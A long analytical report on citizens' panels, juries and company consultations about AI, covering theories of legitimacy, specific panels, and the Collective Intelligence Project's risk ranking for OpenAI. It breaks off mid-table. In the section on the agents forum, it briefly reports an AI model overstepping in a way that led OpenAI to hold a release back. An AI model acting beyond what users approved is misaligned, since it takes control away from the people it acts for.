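The last column matters to the argument that a panel can speak for everyone affected, because a small group with a lot to lose, such as translators or people with a rare disease, will often have nobody on the panel. Organisers can invite members of such a group as witnesses, who can address the panel but can't vote.

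### Landemore's case for the lottery

Sampling error matters less if a panel's authority does not depend on how accurately it represents the public. Twelve jurors are too few to be a reliable sample of the public, but their verdict counts because the law assigns them the decision.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes an ambitious case of this sort in *Open Democracy* (2020). According to a review by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, Landemore separates democratic representation from elections. As an alternative to electoral politics, she wants ordinary citizens at the centre instead of the "extraordinary" people who win office. *How to open representative democracy to the future* quotes her case for replacing elected officials with randomly selected ones.

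Elections give everyone a vote but give few people a realistic chance of holding office. In a lottery nobody votes for the members, but anybody might serve, and those chosen differ from the rest only by luck and go back to their ordinary lives afterwards. Landemore reports that 65% of the members of a French citizens' convention said they did not speak only for themselves, which suggests that many members come to see themselves as representatives even though nobody elected them.

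None of this explains why the members' decisions should bind other people. *Landemore* (2021), a post on a blog about sortition, complains that Landemore's book reduces legitimacy to authorisation. If that reading is right, the book suggests that people who did not choose the members could still have approved the lottery, for instance through a vote or through a legislature they elected. An assembly that an AI company sets up for itself would lack that approval, however carefully the company drew the names.

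### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argued in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that giving mini-publics the power to decide would make a political system less legitimate, and she has since developed the argument at length. People in politics impose policies on others as well as working out which policies are right, she reasons, so they owe those others a justification that takes their views seriously. In her view, a panel that decides on everyone's behalf skips this justification and expects the rest of the public to defer blindly.

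"Blindly" has a precise meaning here. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes three ways in which deference can be blind:

- Politically blind deference means having no reason to expect that the other person's decision will match the one you would make yourself if you thought it through with the relevant information.
- Reflectively blind deference means having no reason at all for choosing this person to defer to.
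- Informationally blind deference means knowing nothing about the issue.

Lafont objects only to politically blind deference. Someone who knows nothing about zero-day exploits can sensibly leave the matter to a representative who shares her values. But if she defers to a panel because it is likely to be correct, her deference is still politically blind, since a correct decision might go against what she cares about.

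Lafont's argument against panels is that their members disagree. If a panel splits 60 to 40, some members share a given citizen's values and some do not, and she thinks the citizen has no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority. She therefore rejects the idea that resembling the people lets a panel speak for them, since its members could all be like everyone else only if everyone were alike.

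This seems too strong. Lafont discusses an example from Robert Goodin, in which a citizen accepts majority rule because of a proof that, under certain conditions, she will get her way most often under that rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly. But similar reasoning applies to a random panel. If 60% of a good sample favour a proposal after hearing the evidence, then roughly 60% of the public would probably favour it too if they heard the same evidence, and a citizen who knows nothing else about what she would conclude has better than even odds of agreeing with the majority.

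The odds are different for someone who has reason to think her values or situation are unusual, and Lafont's objection does apply to her. She is also the person a majority decision is most likely to hurt. For everyone else, the odds are only as good as the sample, and a sample of 40 self-selected members may not be very good.

Lafont also argues that people must know the reasons for a decision to accept it as their own, because different reasons commit them to different things. Better sampling would not answer this objection. In her example, a majority might permit gene editing in human embryos because it is harmless, or because the benefits outweigh a real risk. Similarly, a panel might approve an AI model because it thinks the danger is negligible, or because it thinks a considerable danger is worth accepting for medical research. A citizen who knows only the verdict can't tell what it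 implies for the next model.

Lafont still objects if citizens approve the lottery in advance. She reads Mansbridge as assuming that citizens do not defer blindly as long as they authorise the decision-maker and can revoke that authorisation. Lafont replies that citizens could authorise a dictator on the same terms, and nobody would call the result a democracy. The comparison is a little unfair to a panel that meets for four days on one question, but it shows that citizens can consent to a procedure without controlling its outcome.

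In *The Lottocratic Mentality*, Lafont and Urbinati (2025) extend this criticism to proposals to let randomly selected assemblies make laws. They call the thinking behind these proposals a form of technopopulism because it combines a populist claim to embody the people with a technocratic promise of better decisions. They also object to the many being ruled by a few people chosen by chance. Voters can remove a politician, but people outside an assembly neither choose its members nor can remove them.

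However, the people at risk from a frontier model did not choose OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group either, and they cannot remove anyone from it. They also have less reason to expect its members to share their priorities than they would with a random panel. Lafont's objection is a good reason not to give a panel the final say, and it applies even more strongly to leaving that say with the company.

### Published reasons, a referendum or an advisory role

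If a panel publishes its reasons, outsiders can check whether the majority argued from values they share, which partly meets Lafont's demand for justification. She agrees with the political scientists André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg that people should look further into the arguments when a panel contradicts their opinion, when they are undecided, or when the panel was nearly evenly split. But with AI, some of the evidence may be secret. If a panel approved a model's cyber safeguards after a confidential briefing on how to defeat them, it could not publish the most important part of its reasoning.

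A referendum lets everyone accept or reject what the panel proposes. In 2004 the British Columbia assembly recommended a new electoral system, and 57.7% of voters backed it the following year, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. The proposal failed because the government required 60%. By contrast, Flanigan and colleagues credit Ireland's citizens' assembly with leading to the legalisation of abortion in 2018.

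Referendums only partly solve the problem of deference, because some voters will follow the panel. Lafont imagines a proposal that would have won 65% of the vote but gets 80% because people with no view of their own trust the recommendation. Its opponents then face what looks like overwhelming public support. Referendums are also slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and no electorate could vote on models at that rate. An electorate could vote on a general rule, such as how much risk of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable, but only within one country.

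Lafont herself prefers panels to be advisory. In passages from her 2020 book, reproduced in *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she suggests that panels could help people contest decisions. If a panel's considered view differs from majority opinion, a minority can use it to reopen the argument. She also thinks mini-publics are unusually good at including marginalised voices. Nobody has to defer to an advisory panel, so the objection to blind deference no longer applies. But a developer can ignore the panel's advice, so the people at risk get a hearing at most.

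### Do outsiders accept what a panel decides?

Whether people accept a panel's decision is a separate question from whether the panel had a right to make it, as Lafont also insists. But a company or government that wants to use a panel will want to know whether people will accept what the panel decides.

In 2020, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien published a survey of people who had not taken part in a citizens' assembly. Respondents who saw the members as "like them" were significantly more likely to accept the assembly's overall outcome, even after the researchers controlled for whether they liked that outcome. This is a correlation, and part of it may arise because people who trust assemblies also feel closer to their members. Lafont objects that the survey does not establish in what respect members have to be similar. Respondents seemed to mean ordinary people as opposed to politicians,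 but when there was a specific issue, they wanted members who shared the trait that mattered for it. They also wanted people from the opposing camp in the assembly.

Kalayci and colleagues looked at which similarities matter. They showed people in the UK pairs of imaginary assembly members and asked which would represent them better. Each profile gave the member's gender, age, ethnicity, education, disability, region and type of area, which the researchers varied at random. The 1,151 people in the first survey judged five pairs for a general assembly, where the profiles also showed political party, and five for a climate assembly, where they showed concern about climate change. Another 576 people judged ten pairs for a climate assembly, with profiles that showed both party and climate concern.

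Party mattered most by far in the general assembly. In the climate assembly, concern about climate change mattered most when party was not included, but party mattered more when both were included. Climate concern still had a larger effect than any demographic trait. Organisers who balance a panel by age and region are therefore matching people on traits they care about less. The results also fit Lafont's account rather well, since people who feel represented by those who agree with them will feel represented by only part of any mixed panel. But the participants were judging imaginary individuals, and a person might accept a decision from a panel whose members she would not have picked.

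In other experiments, researchers told people about a panel's make-up and then asked how legitimate they found it. According to Kalayci and colleagues' summary, demographic and political imbalances can reduce perceived legitimacy, although the effect varies between studies and respondents.

The hardest test is losers' consent, political scientists' term for people accepting a decision they dislike. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 online workers on policies such as a higher minimum wage. They randomly varied whether an AI system interviewed participants and whether participants could explore a display of other people's views, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. All participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate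 and reported more trust and understanding, though they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed. The experiment involved no assembly and no real stakes, but the result suggests that a panel might win more acceptance if it published its members' experiences along with their arguments.

### AI agents as participants

If an assembly has too few seats, software could in principle supply millions. Several projects in 2026 have AI agents deliberate in place of people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a study carried out largely at Google DeepMind, in which 746 Americans helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Participants joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and then speak for them, or gave an interview to a single AI model that wrote the policy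 alone.

Participants liked speaking for themselves best, with an average satisfaction of 7.6 out of 10, against 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single model. On a questionnaire about fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap between the single model and speaking for oneself. Each discussion included only one human, however, so nobody compared agents with an actual assembly. When the researchers asked people whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other humans, opinion split evenly.

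The agents also did not have equal influence. In 5,947 deliberations among agents representing invented people, an agent pulled the result further towards its person's wishes when it was told to write more or cooperate less. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude rather than a competitor's model. A lottery at least gives everyone the same odds of being chosen, but with agents, a person's influence could depend on how well she writes a prompt. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

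In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where agents join debates while their users are away. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than opinions based on an interview about the topic did (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions were based on interviews, but the agents' opinions seem to have reflected the language model at least as much as the users.

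An agent can represent an affected person's claim only if that person exists. An invented person cannot lose her job or die in a hospital that attackers have shut down, so she has no such claim. Simulating thousands of invented people may help to predict what real people would say, but it does not give real people a say in the decision. Low and colleagues note that people simulated in this way cannot see, sanction or correct what the model does.

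An agent that acts for a real person is more like a lawyer, and the claim remains hers. By Lafont's own test, such an agent could even do better than a random panel, because a good interview gives its user reason to expect that it will argue for what she wants. The uniform opinions on Habermolt weaken that reason. Users can inspect and edit what their agents write there, but an agent may join a debate without its user knowing, and then she has hardly had a hearing. She also has not listened to any witnesses or had to answer anyone who disagrees with her.

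Using agents to represent people in a decision about releasing a model would also create a conflict of interest. The agents would probably run on models from the same few developers whose criteria were under discussion. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, the agents that represented people ran on Google's Gemini.

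## What have citizens' panels said about AI, and who acted on it?

Citizens' panels in several countries have deliberated about AI, on subjects from medical diagnosis to Europe's place in the world. None of the panels described below had to decide whether a company should release a frontier model. An Australian jury on AI in health care came closest, because its question allowed jurors to answer that doctors should not use the technology at all.

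### The Australian jury on medical AI

Researchers led by the University of Wollongong convened the jury in March 2023 with public research money. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (2024), by Carter, Aquino and colleagues, describes the recruitment. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects members for such panels, wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households. Only 109 eligible people volunteered, or 1.8%, and an algorithm drew 30 jurors who roughly matched the population in gender, age, education and place of residence. People who worked in medicine or on AI could not take part. Each juror received 1,015 Australian dollars.

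The organisers asked jurors under what circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Jurors spent at least six hours on this online and then about 18 hours together in Sydney. The total of at least 24 hours is somewhat less than the 30 that the draft standards require of a citizens' assembly. Jurors watched talks by four experts on how medical AI works, how doctors diagnose disease now, and AI's possible benefits and harms. All four experts were also authors of the study, though each had the other three check a draft of the talk.

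The jurors accepted medical AI on conditions. Grouped by subject, their fifteen recommendations call for:

- a national charter for AI in health care, managed by an independent body whose chair has no ties to the health system or to investors;
- continual evaluation, to make sure that the benefits to patients and staff outweigh the harms;
- access for all Australians, and guidelines on patients' rights that respect their choices;
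- training for health workers before they use a system, and clear directions from professional bodies;
- compulsory monitoring, auditing and reporting, including of bad outcomes and misuse;
- a statement to the regulator of each system's purpose, efficacy, training data, flaws and limits;
- performance equal to or better than current standard practice, as a condition of approval;
- training data that represents Australia's population;
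- independent assessment of the research behind a system, and trials that reflect real clinical practice;
- free and open-source software where possible;
- a funded programme of public education.

A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors, and thirteen of the fifteen passed unanimously. Two jurors had doubts about extending the right of access beyond citizens and residents. One objected to making diverse datasets compulsory, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better. With agreement this broad, sampling error hardly matters. But no one volunteered from about 98% of the households, and Carter and colleagues accept that the jurors may have been more civic-minded and more interested in the subject than other Australians.

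The condition on performance is a threshold for release. It contains no number, but anyone who measures how well doctors do today can supply one. The condition is harder to apply when a system is better than doctors in one respect and worse in another. Suppose doctors screen 10,000 people, find 48 of the 60 cancers among them, and wrongly recall 400 healthy people. It is unclear whether an AI system that finds 54 of the cancers but recalls 700 healthy people would pass, because the jury didn't say how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found. The condition also needs a current practice to compare with, such as screening by doctors. There is no accepted rate at which AI systems may help people attack power stations.

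Carter and colleagues published the jury's recommendations in May 2024, thirteen months after the jury finished and four months after the Australian government gave its interim response to a consultation on safe AI. They offer the recommendations as guidance to clinicians, policy makers and developers, and don't mention any organisation that had promised to respond to the jury. Australia's medical products regulator already evaluated training data, which the jury had asked for, but the charter and the independent body would have been new.

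Carter and colleagues also summarise earlier British exercises. In 2019, two juries of 18 people, in Manchester and Coventry, spent five days on whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. The jurors preferred accuracy only in the medical scenarios. So lay people can settle a trade-off between two goods, and do so differently for different uses, if they are asked to. The other exercises covered broader questions. A jury of 29 discussed automated decisions in 2018, and a council of 50 spent 60 hours over nine months discussing biometric technologies. Both called for independent evaluation, clear responsibility and a way for people to refuse.

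### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

Researchers also organised the Swiss assembly of November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, ran it with the University of Geneva and funded it with a foundation. According to the AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI and 177 said they could attend for four days. A weighted lottery then drew 40 members, with targets for age, sex, education and political position.

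The questionnaire shows that people well to the right were underrepresented among the volunteers. They made up 11.2% of survey respondents who placed themselves on the political scale, but only 6.8% of volunteers who did so. The lottery raised their share to 8.1%. The organisers could also have corrected for how worried people were about AI, since all the volunteers had answered that question, but they did not include it in their targets.

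The members had no single question to answer. The organisers wanted their concerns and expectations, and then concrete proposals for politicians and for society. Over four full days, the members heard experts, sorted what worried them into eight groups of issues, cut these to five and drafted proposals on each. The centre counts 20 proposals, although the English version of the final list numbers 19. They include:

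- a federal office for AI;
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses;
- a label for works made by humans;
- an independent audit body to check compliance with ethical and good-practice criteria;
- a task force against cybercrime.

In a general message, the members added that they did not want AI to make decisions in their place and that there should be limits on what AI systems can decide on their own.

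The list differs from the concerns people reported in the survey. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were that concerned about job losses. Job losses became one of the assembly's five issues, but none of the numbered proposals deals with loss of control. The members may have found other problems more pressing after hearing the evidence. They may also have preferred problems that a Swiss authority could do something about.

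One proposal asks for lasting public funding of AI research and names EPFL first among the possible recipients. An EPFL professor had given the introductory lecture, which covered Swiss AI initiatives, and spoke again on the second day. The request may still be reasonable. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 on a scale that ran to 11, but they were rating how neutral the organisers seemed, and people who have heard mostly from one institute are not well placed to notice what it left out.

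Two members of the national parliament spoke to the assembly on the first day, but no public authority had commissioned it. The EPFL AI Center says the next steps are to publicise the proposals and explore how they might inform later debates.

### The Belgian panel

Belgium's foreign ministry commissioned a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while the country held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, and hired three firms to run it. The Belgian presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that 1,170 of the 16,200 people who received a letter agreed to take part (7.2%), and the organisers drew 60 of them. The organisers sent half of the letters to people in less favourable circumstances, who accept such invitations less often, and reserved about a third of the seats for people aged 16 to 25. Each member received 320 euros for three weekends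 in Brussels.

The panel considered how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what political and private decision-makers should focus on over the next five years. The organisers asked for a vision instead of recommendations because they expected technical advice to go out of date quickly. They also left out how the technology works, reasoning that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological".

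The members agreed on nine key messages almost unanimously. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, called monopolies in AI development unsustainable, and asked governments to count AI's energy and water use in their climate goals. They wanted people involved throughout any important decision that uses AI, such as a diagnosis or a loan, not just at the end. Their most specific demand was that the law treat deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as a high risk, and they were surprised that the EU's AI Act treated them as a low one. Among the "avenues to explore", which carry less weight than the key messages, they proposed giving Europe the power to make companies withdraw AI systems from the market for misuse or for breaking European rules.

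On a questionnaire scale from 1 to 5, the members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 before the panel to 3.8 after it, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Yet they put work first among their messages and listed rising unemployment and lost pay among the risks. A company that saw only the questionnaire would miss their continuing concern about jobs.

In Democracy Technologies (2024), Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, says it would be "amazing" if the findings shaped the EU's strategic agenda or if a later presidency held its own assembly. Belgium's foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) went further, announcing that the panel's vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government and inform their policies. AGE Platform Europe reports that a Commission vice-president agreed at the closing event that AI should "leave no one behind",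 one of the panel's own phrases. These are promises and compliments, and none of them identifies a decision that changed because of the panel.

### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that the Belgian panel was never meant to change a decision. They attended every weekend of that panel and of the Commission's 2023 panel of 150 Europeans on virtual worlds. They use "citizenwashing" to mean that an institution creates the illusion of acting for a representative group of people while ruling out any serious use of what those people say. They think both panels built support for policies the EU had already adopted and large technology companies had helped to shape.

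Part of their evidence is how the questions were framed. The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, which left no room to ask whether anyone should develop them. The Belgian questions likewise took the further development of AI for granted. The Belgian panel also first met more than two months after the EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so its objection to the treatment of deepfakes came after the negotiators had finished.

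The choice of speakers is more troubling. On the virtual worlds panel, participants watched a promotional film by the carmaker Renault without hearing a critical view to balance it. The Belgian panel heard more than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, but none from trade unions or digital rights groups. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers worried about how critical the members were in the early sessions and changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. The members' trust in AI rose by more than a point during the panel, and nobody can tell how much of the rise came from learning and how much from the selection of speakers. To separate the two, the organisers would have had to run a second panel with different speakers, since a control group would not have been enough.

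Petit and Oleart are less convincing about the results. They say the Belgian messages on economic matters focus mainly on private investment, low taxation and public-private partnerships, with little about social or environmental harm. But the panel devoted a whole message to AI's environmental cost and proposed fining suppliers whose uses of AI fail an assessment. It also suggested a tax on profits from AI, said a universal basic income was worth considering, and told the EU that its new law was wrong about deepfakes. If the organisers wanted the panel to endorse existing policy, they only partly succeeded.

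The criticism fits the virtual worlds panel better. Of its 23 recommendations, more than a quarter dealt with research, innovation and the labour market, while only one mentioned binding legislation and only one penalties for companies. Petit and Oleart see nothing wrong with citizens agreeing with a policy, but they object that the people who wanted the agreement also controlled what the citizens heard.

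### Forums run for Meta and other companies

Meta consults the public through deliberative polls run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first poll on generative AI took place in October 2023 and asked how chatbots should advise people and interact with them. It had 1,545 participants (Stanford CDDRL, *Science and Technology*), and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on their answers. According to Tech Policy Press, such forums repeatedly find that people are open to many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed.

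Meta held another forum in October 2024, as companies were moving from chatbots to agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* bases the exercise on the claim that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. This version of the argument from being affected supports a right to a hearing.

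In November 2025 Meta held a forum on agents with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not partners. According to Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people took part, in nationally representative samples from the United States and India. They considered how people should use agents and where agents are most valuable. Participants met online in small groups and questioned experts, using briefing material that academics and non-profit organisations had checked for balance. Neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's includes the number of hours this took.

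Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to such uses if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and to have it ask about their cultural norms instead of guessing. The demand for approval suggests that people care about the kind of overstepping that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it doesn't show how often they would tolerate it.

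Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step and expresses hope that the forum will serve as a blueprint, but names no product or policy that Meta changed. Stanford FSI announced a larger forum for 2026 with more companies.

The Stanford lab also ran a forum for Meta about AI wearables, which covered the trade-offs in sharing data and who should decide on the use of AI glasses in different settings (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado on proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law. That law deals with predictive systems that make decisions about people, not with generative AI, but the poll at least covered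 provisions that a legislature could keep or change.

### Two company exercises on model behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how their models should behave. Neither exercise was a full deliberation, because the participants heard no witnesses and did not have to reach a judgment together.

Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. A "constitution" here is a list of principles that a company uses to train a model. About 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population, voted online on statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each, which would take an hour at most. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements,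 then turned the remaining statements that had wide support into principles.

Roughly half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched ideas in the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

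Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole, but its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, mentions a principle informed by the exercise. Under this principle, the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. The company reported that the principle reduced stereotyping.

In August 2025, OpenAI published its exercise on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries compared possible answers to prompts on contested subjects, and OpenAI checked whether their preferences matched the Model Spec. They mostly did. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages, declined to change others, and publicly explained its choices.

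### How the results fit a release criterion

In four of the exercises, participants deliberated on general questions about AI. The table sorts the results of these four by the parts of a release criterion, and a separate column lists the other procedures participants asked for.

| Exercise | Harm | Measurement | Threshold | Standard of proof | Other procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian jury | Medical errors, bias, unequal access | Independent research, realistic trials, monitoring in use | As good as current practice | Developer must disclose flaws and limits to the regulator | Charter, independent body, staff training |
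| Swiss assembly | Job losses, cybercrime, scams, dependency | Independent audits | None | None | Federal office, limits on autonomous decisions |
| Belgian panel | Job losses, monopolies, environmental damage, deepfakes | Assessment of AI uses against criteria | None, but deepfakes to count as high risk | None | Human involvement throughout |
| Forum on agents | Mainly implied, by caution about medicine and finance | None | None | None | User approval, disclosure |

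The panels mostly named harms or asked for institutions and procedures. By a rough count, five of the 19 numbered Swiss proposals and four of the nine Belgian messages name a harm, and nine of the 15 Australian recommendations and seven of the Swiss proposals call for an institution or a procedure. The Belgians, the Swiss and the forum on agents all asked in some form for humans to keep control of AI systems' decisions. None of the panels set a numerical threshold, and only the Australians said anything about how a developer should prove that a system is good enough. The two company exercises produced preferences about a model's answers, which can show what people regard as harmful but not how dangerous a model may be.

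The harms the panels raised are also mostly different from those in the developers' criteria. Like OpenAI, the panels worried about cyberattacks, but their other concerns were jobs, fake images, dependency and the power of a few companies. The Belgian panel thought AI-generated disinformation threatened democracy, whereas OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion. This doesn't prove that persuasion belongs in a release criterion. Some of these harms may call for taxes or labour law, and refusing to release a model wouldn't be a sensible way to deal with a monopoly. But the panels show that people who think about AI for several days don't arrive at the developers' list by themselves.

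Hardly anyone has asked lay people to set thresholds, so it would be wrong to conclude that they can't. The Belgian organisers discouraged recommendations and excluded the technology from the discussion, and the Swiss members chose their own subjects. The one jury that considered the conditions for using a particular kind of system produced a threshold of sorts, and the juries in Manchester and Coventry gave usable answers to a question about accuracy. Neither case shows that a panel could quantify an acceptable risk of catastrophe, which is much harder than comparing a machine with a doctor.

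### Did anyone act on the results?

The documented changes came from the exercises with the least deliberation. Each Australian juror worked for about two dozen hours and each Belgian panelist for six days, but neither exercise led to an identified change in policy. Two short online exercises did lead to changes: Anthropic added a principle to Claude's training after one, and OpenAI altered passages of the Model Spec after the other. The most likely explanation is that the two companies owned the documents they were asking about, so they could compare the public's answers with their own text and edit it without anyone else's agreement. The Belgian panel addressed the EU, its member states, companies and society at large, none of which had promised to reply to each point.

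The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* claims wider influence for the project's Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations. It says partners including Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and shape their "evaluation agendas". If so, public input has influenced the measurement part of release criteria, at least the choice of what to test for. But the claim comes from the organiser and is too general to check.

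The two company cases suggest that consultation is not always for show. Anthropic trained a model on principles it had not written, published the comparison and kept something from the exercise. OpenAI responded to the disagreements it rejected, which gives people more of a hearing than thanking them does. But both changes required little sacrifice, since a more considerate chatbot is also a better product and OpenAI's respondents mostly agreed with what it had already written. The exercises do not show what either company would do if the public asked it to delay a profitable release, because neither company asked these participants about its thresholds. OpenAI also supported a ranking of AI risks in 2023, but a ranking does not determine when a model can be released.

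Two facts help to show whether a panel was only for display: whether the decision was still open when the panel met, and whether the commissioner answered the panel's unwelcome points. The panel's verdict is not enough, because a critic can say that a panel that agrees with the commissioner has merely lent its approval, and that one that disagrees without effect has been ignored. On deepfakes, the Belgian panel fails the first test, since the AI Act was already agreed. OpenAI's exercise passes both, though only for the behaviour of its models. The Australian jury could not be used to disguise a decision, because it had no commissioner with the power to make one, but this also meant that nobody had to listen to it.

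Developers who consult a panel on a release criterion will face the same temptations as the Belgian organisers, with more money at stake. They know the most about the model, so they would supply much of the evidence, and they might prefer to ask how to release a model safely instead of whether to release it. Panel members tend to view AI more favourably after learning about it, as happened in Belgium and Switzerland. This may be because their fears were exaggerated, but a developer would welcome the change whatever its cause. A panel's approval would therefore mean more if someone other than the developer had chosen the question and the witnesses.

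## What happened when the public ranked AI risks for OpenAI?

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, chose the question for OpenAI's 2023 ranking of AI risks and announced in advance how the answers would be used. According to its *Alignment Assemblies*, the outcomes would inform "model evaluations and release criteria", as well as standards and regulation. The project justifies this with a version of the argument from being affected: a small share of the people likely to be affected by these decisions choose when to release a model and how much risk is appropriate.

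The Collective Intelligence Project's report on the exercise, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), calls OpenAI a "committed audience", meaning that the company had promised only to join a discussion with some of the participants, consider the findings and respond to them. It had not agreed to change a test or a threshold. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, still repeated the claim about release criteria on OpenAI's forum that September.

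### How the exercise worked

Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans voted on a website called All Our Ideas. As a group they matched the census in age, gender, income and region. Each person repeatedly chose between two endings to the sentence "When it comes to making AI safe for the public ..." Participants could also add their own endings, which the site showed to later voters.

The organisers wrote the first 92 statements in the pool. They wanted results that could lead to new tests of AI models, so they covered kinds of harm, who might suffer them, and how to measure and reduce them (who should do it, how often, and whether the public should see the results). They removed submissions that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, along with any they could not act on, and reworded some that were hard to follow. Participants contributed 44 of the final 136 statements.

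Six participants later met OpenAI at a roundtable. The organisers chose them from the first few people who had expressed interest, after speaking to those people for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious. The roundtable group therefore wasn't matched to the census, and its members were keen and quick to reply.

### What a priority score measures

All Our Ideas began at Princeton University, where, according to All Our Ideas' *About this project*, it grew out of an attempt to collect and prioritise students' ideas. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, set out the method. A statement's score is the estimated chance, out of 100, that it will beat a randomly chosen other statement when a randomly chosen participant compares them. The website calculates this with a simple formula:

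score = (wins + 1) / ((wins + 1) + (losses + 1)) × 100

The score adds one to a statement's wins and one to its losses, so a statement that wins 133 comparisons and loses 65 gets 134 / (134 + 66) × 100 = 67. A statement with no votes gets 50. Adding the ones keeps early votes from producing extreme scores, but a statement that has won its only comparison also gets 67, so a score means little without its vote count. The site shows pairs with few votes more often, to help newer statements catch up.

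The Collective Intelligence Project describes its priority score differently, as based on the ratio of wins to losses. The published scores can't literally be such ratios, because they run from 20 to 67, and even the least popular statement would have won 20 times for every loss. The statements can't all win more often than they lose, since every win for one is a loss for another. The scores make sense as winning percentages, and they most likely come from the website's formula.

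Salganik and Levy point out two weaknesses in that formula. It doesn't account for whether a statement beat popular or unpopular opponents, and it gives a person who votes 100 times 100 times the influence of a person who votes once. Suppose ten of the 1,000 participants had voted 200 times each and everyone else ten times. Those ten people, 1% of the participants, would have cast 17% of the votes, so the votes could be unrepresentative even if the sample matched the census.

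A slower method avoids both problems. It estimates how much each participant values each statement, using other people's votes to fill in the comparisons she never made, and then calculates the scores from those estimates. In the two surveys that Salganik and Levy analysed, the two methods' results correlated at about 0.95, so the choice of formula may not have mattered much.

Chance matters more near the top of the ranking. The report on the OpenAI exercise gives neither vote counts nor margins of error. In Salganik and Levy's survey on making New York City greener, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses, about 22 each. If participants in the OpenAI exercise responded at that rate, each of the 136 statements would have appeared in about 320 pairs, and a score of 67 would have a margin of error of around five points. Scores of 63 and 67 would then be too close to put in order, though both would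 be clearly higher than 37.

Even a precise score is only relative, because the scores have to average about 50 however grave or trivial the statements are. If all 136 described catastrophes, roughly half would still fall below 50. Salganik and Levy regard the forced choice as an advantage in planning, where money is limited and somebody has to set priorities. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) objects that comparing pairs may not be useful when options can have equal weight and choosing one does not mean giving up the other. Both situations arise in release testing. A developer has a limited number of testers, but it can refuse to release a model that fails on either cyberattacks or hate speech. A ranking is therefore useful only for deciding which test to build first.

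### The results

Participants had written all five of the highest-scoring statements. The table gives them in shortened form, with the five lowest.

| Score | What participants wanted to make sure of |
|---|---|
| 67 | People fully understand the models and don't over-rely on what they don't understand |
| 66 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society |
| 64 | Models can check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and refuse harmful questions |
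| 64 | AI helps people and does not hurt them |
| 63 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how it works |
| 37 | People don't become too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners |
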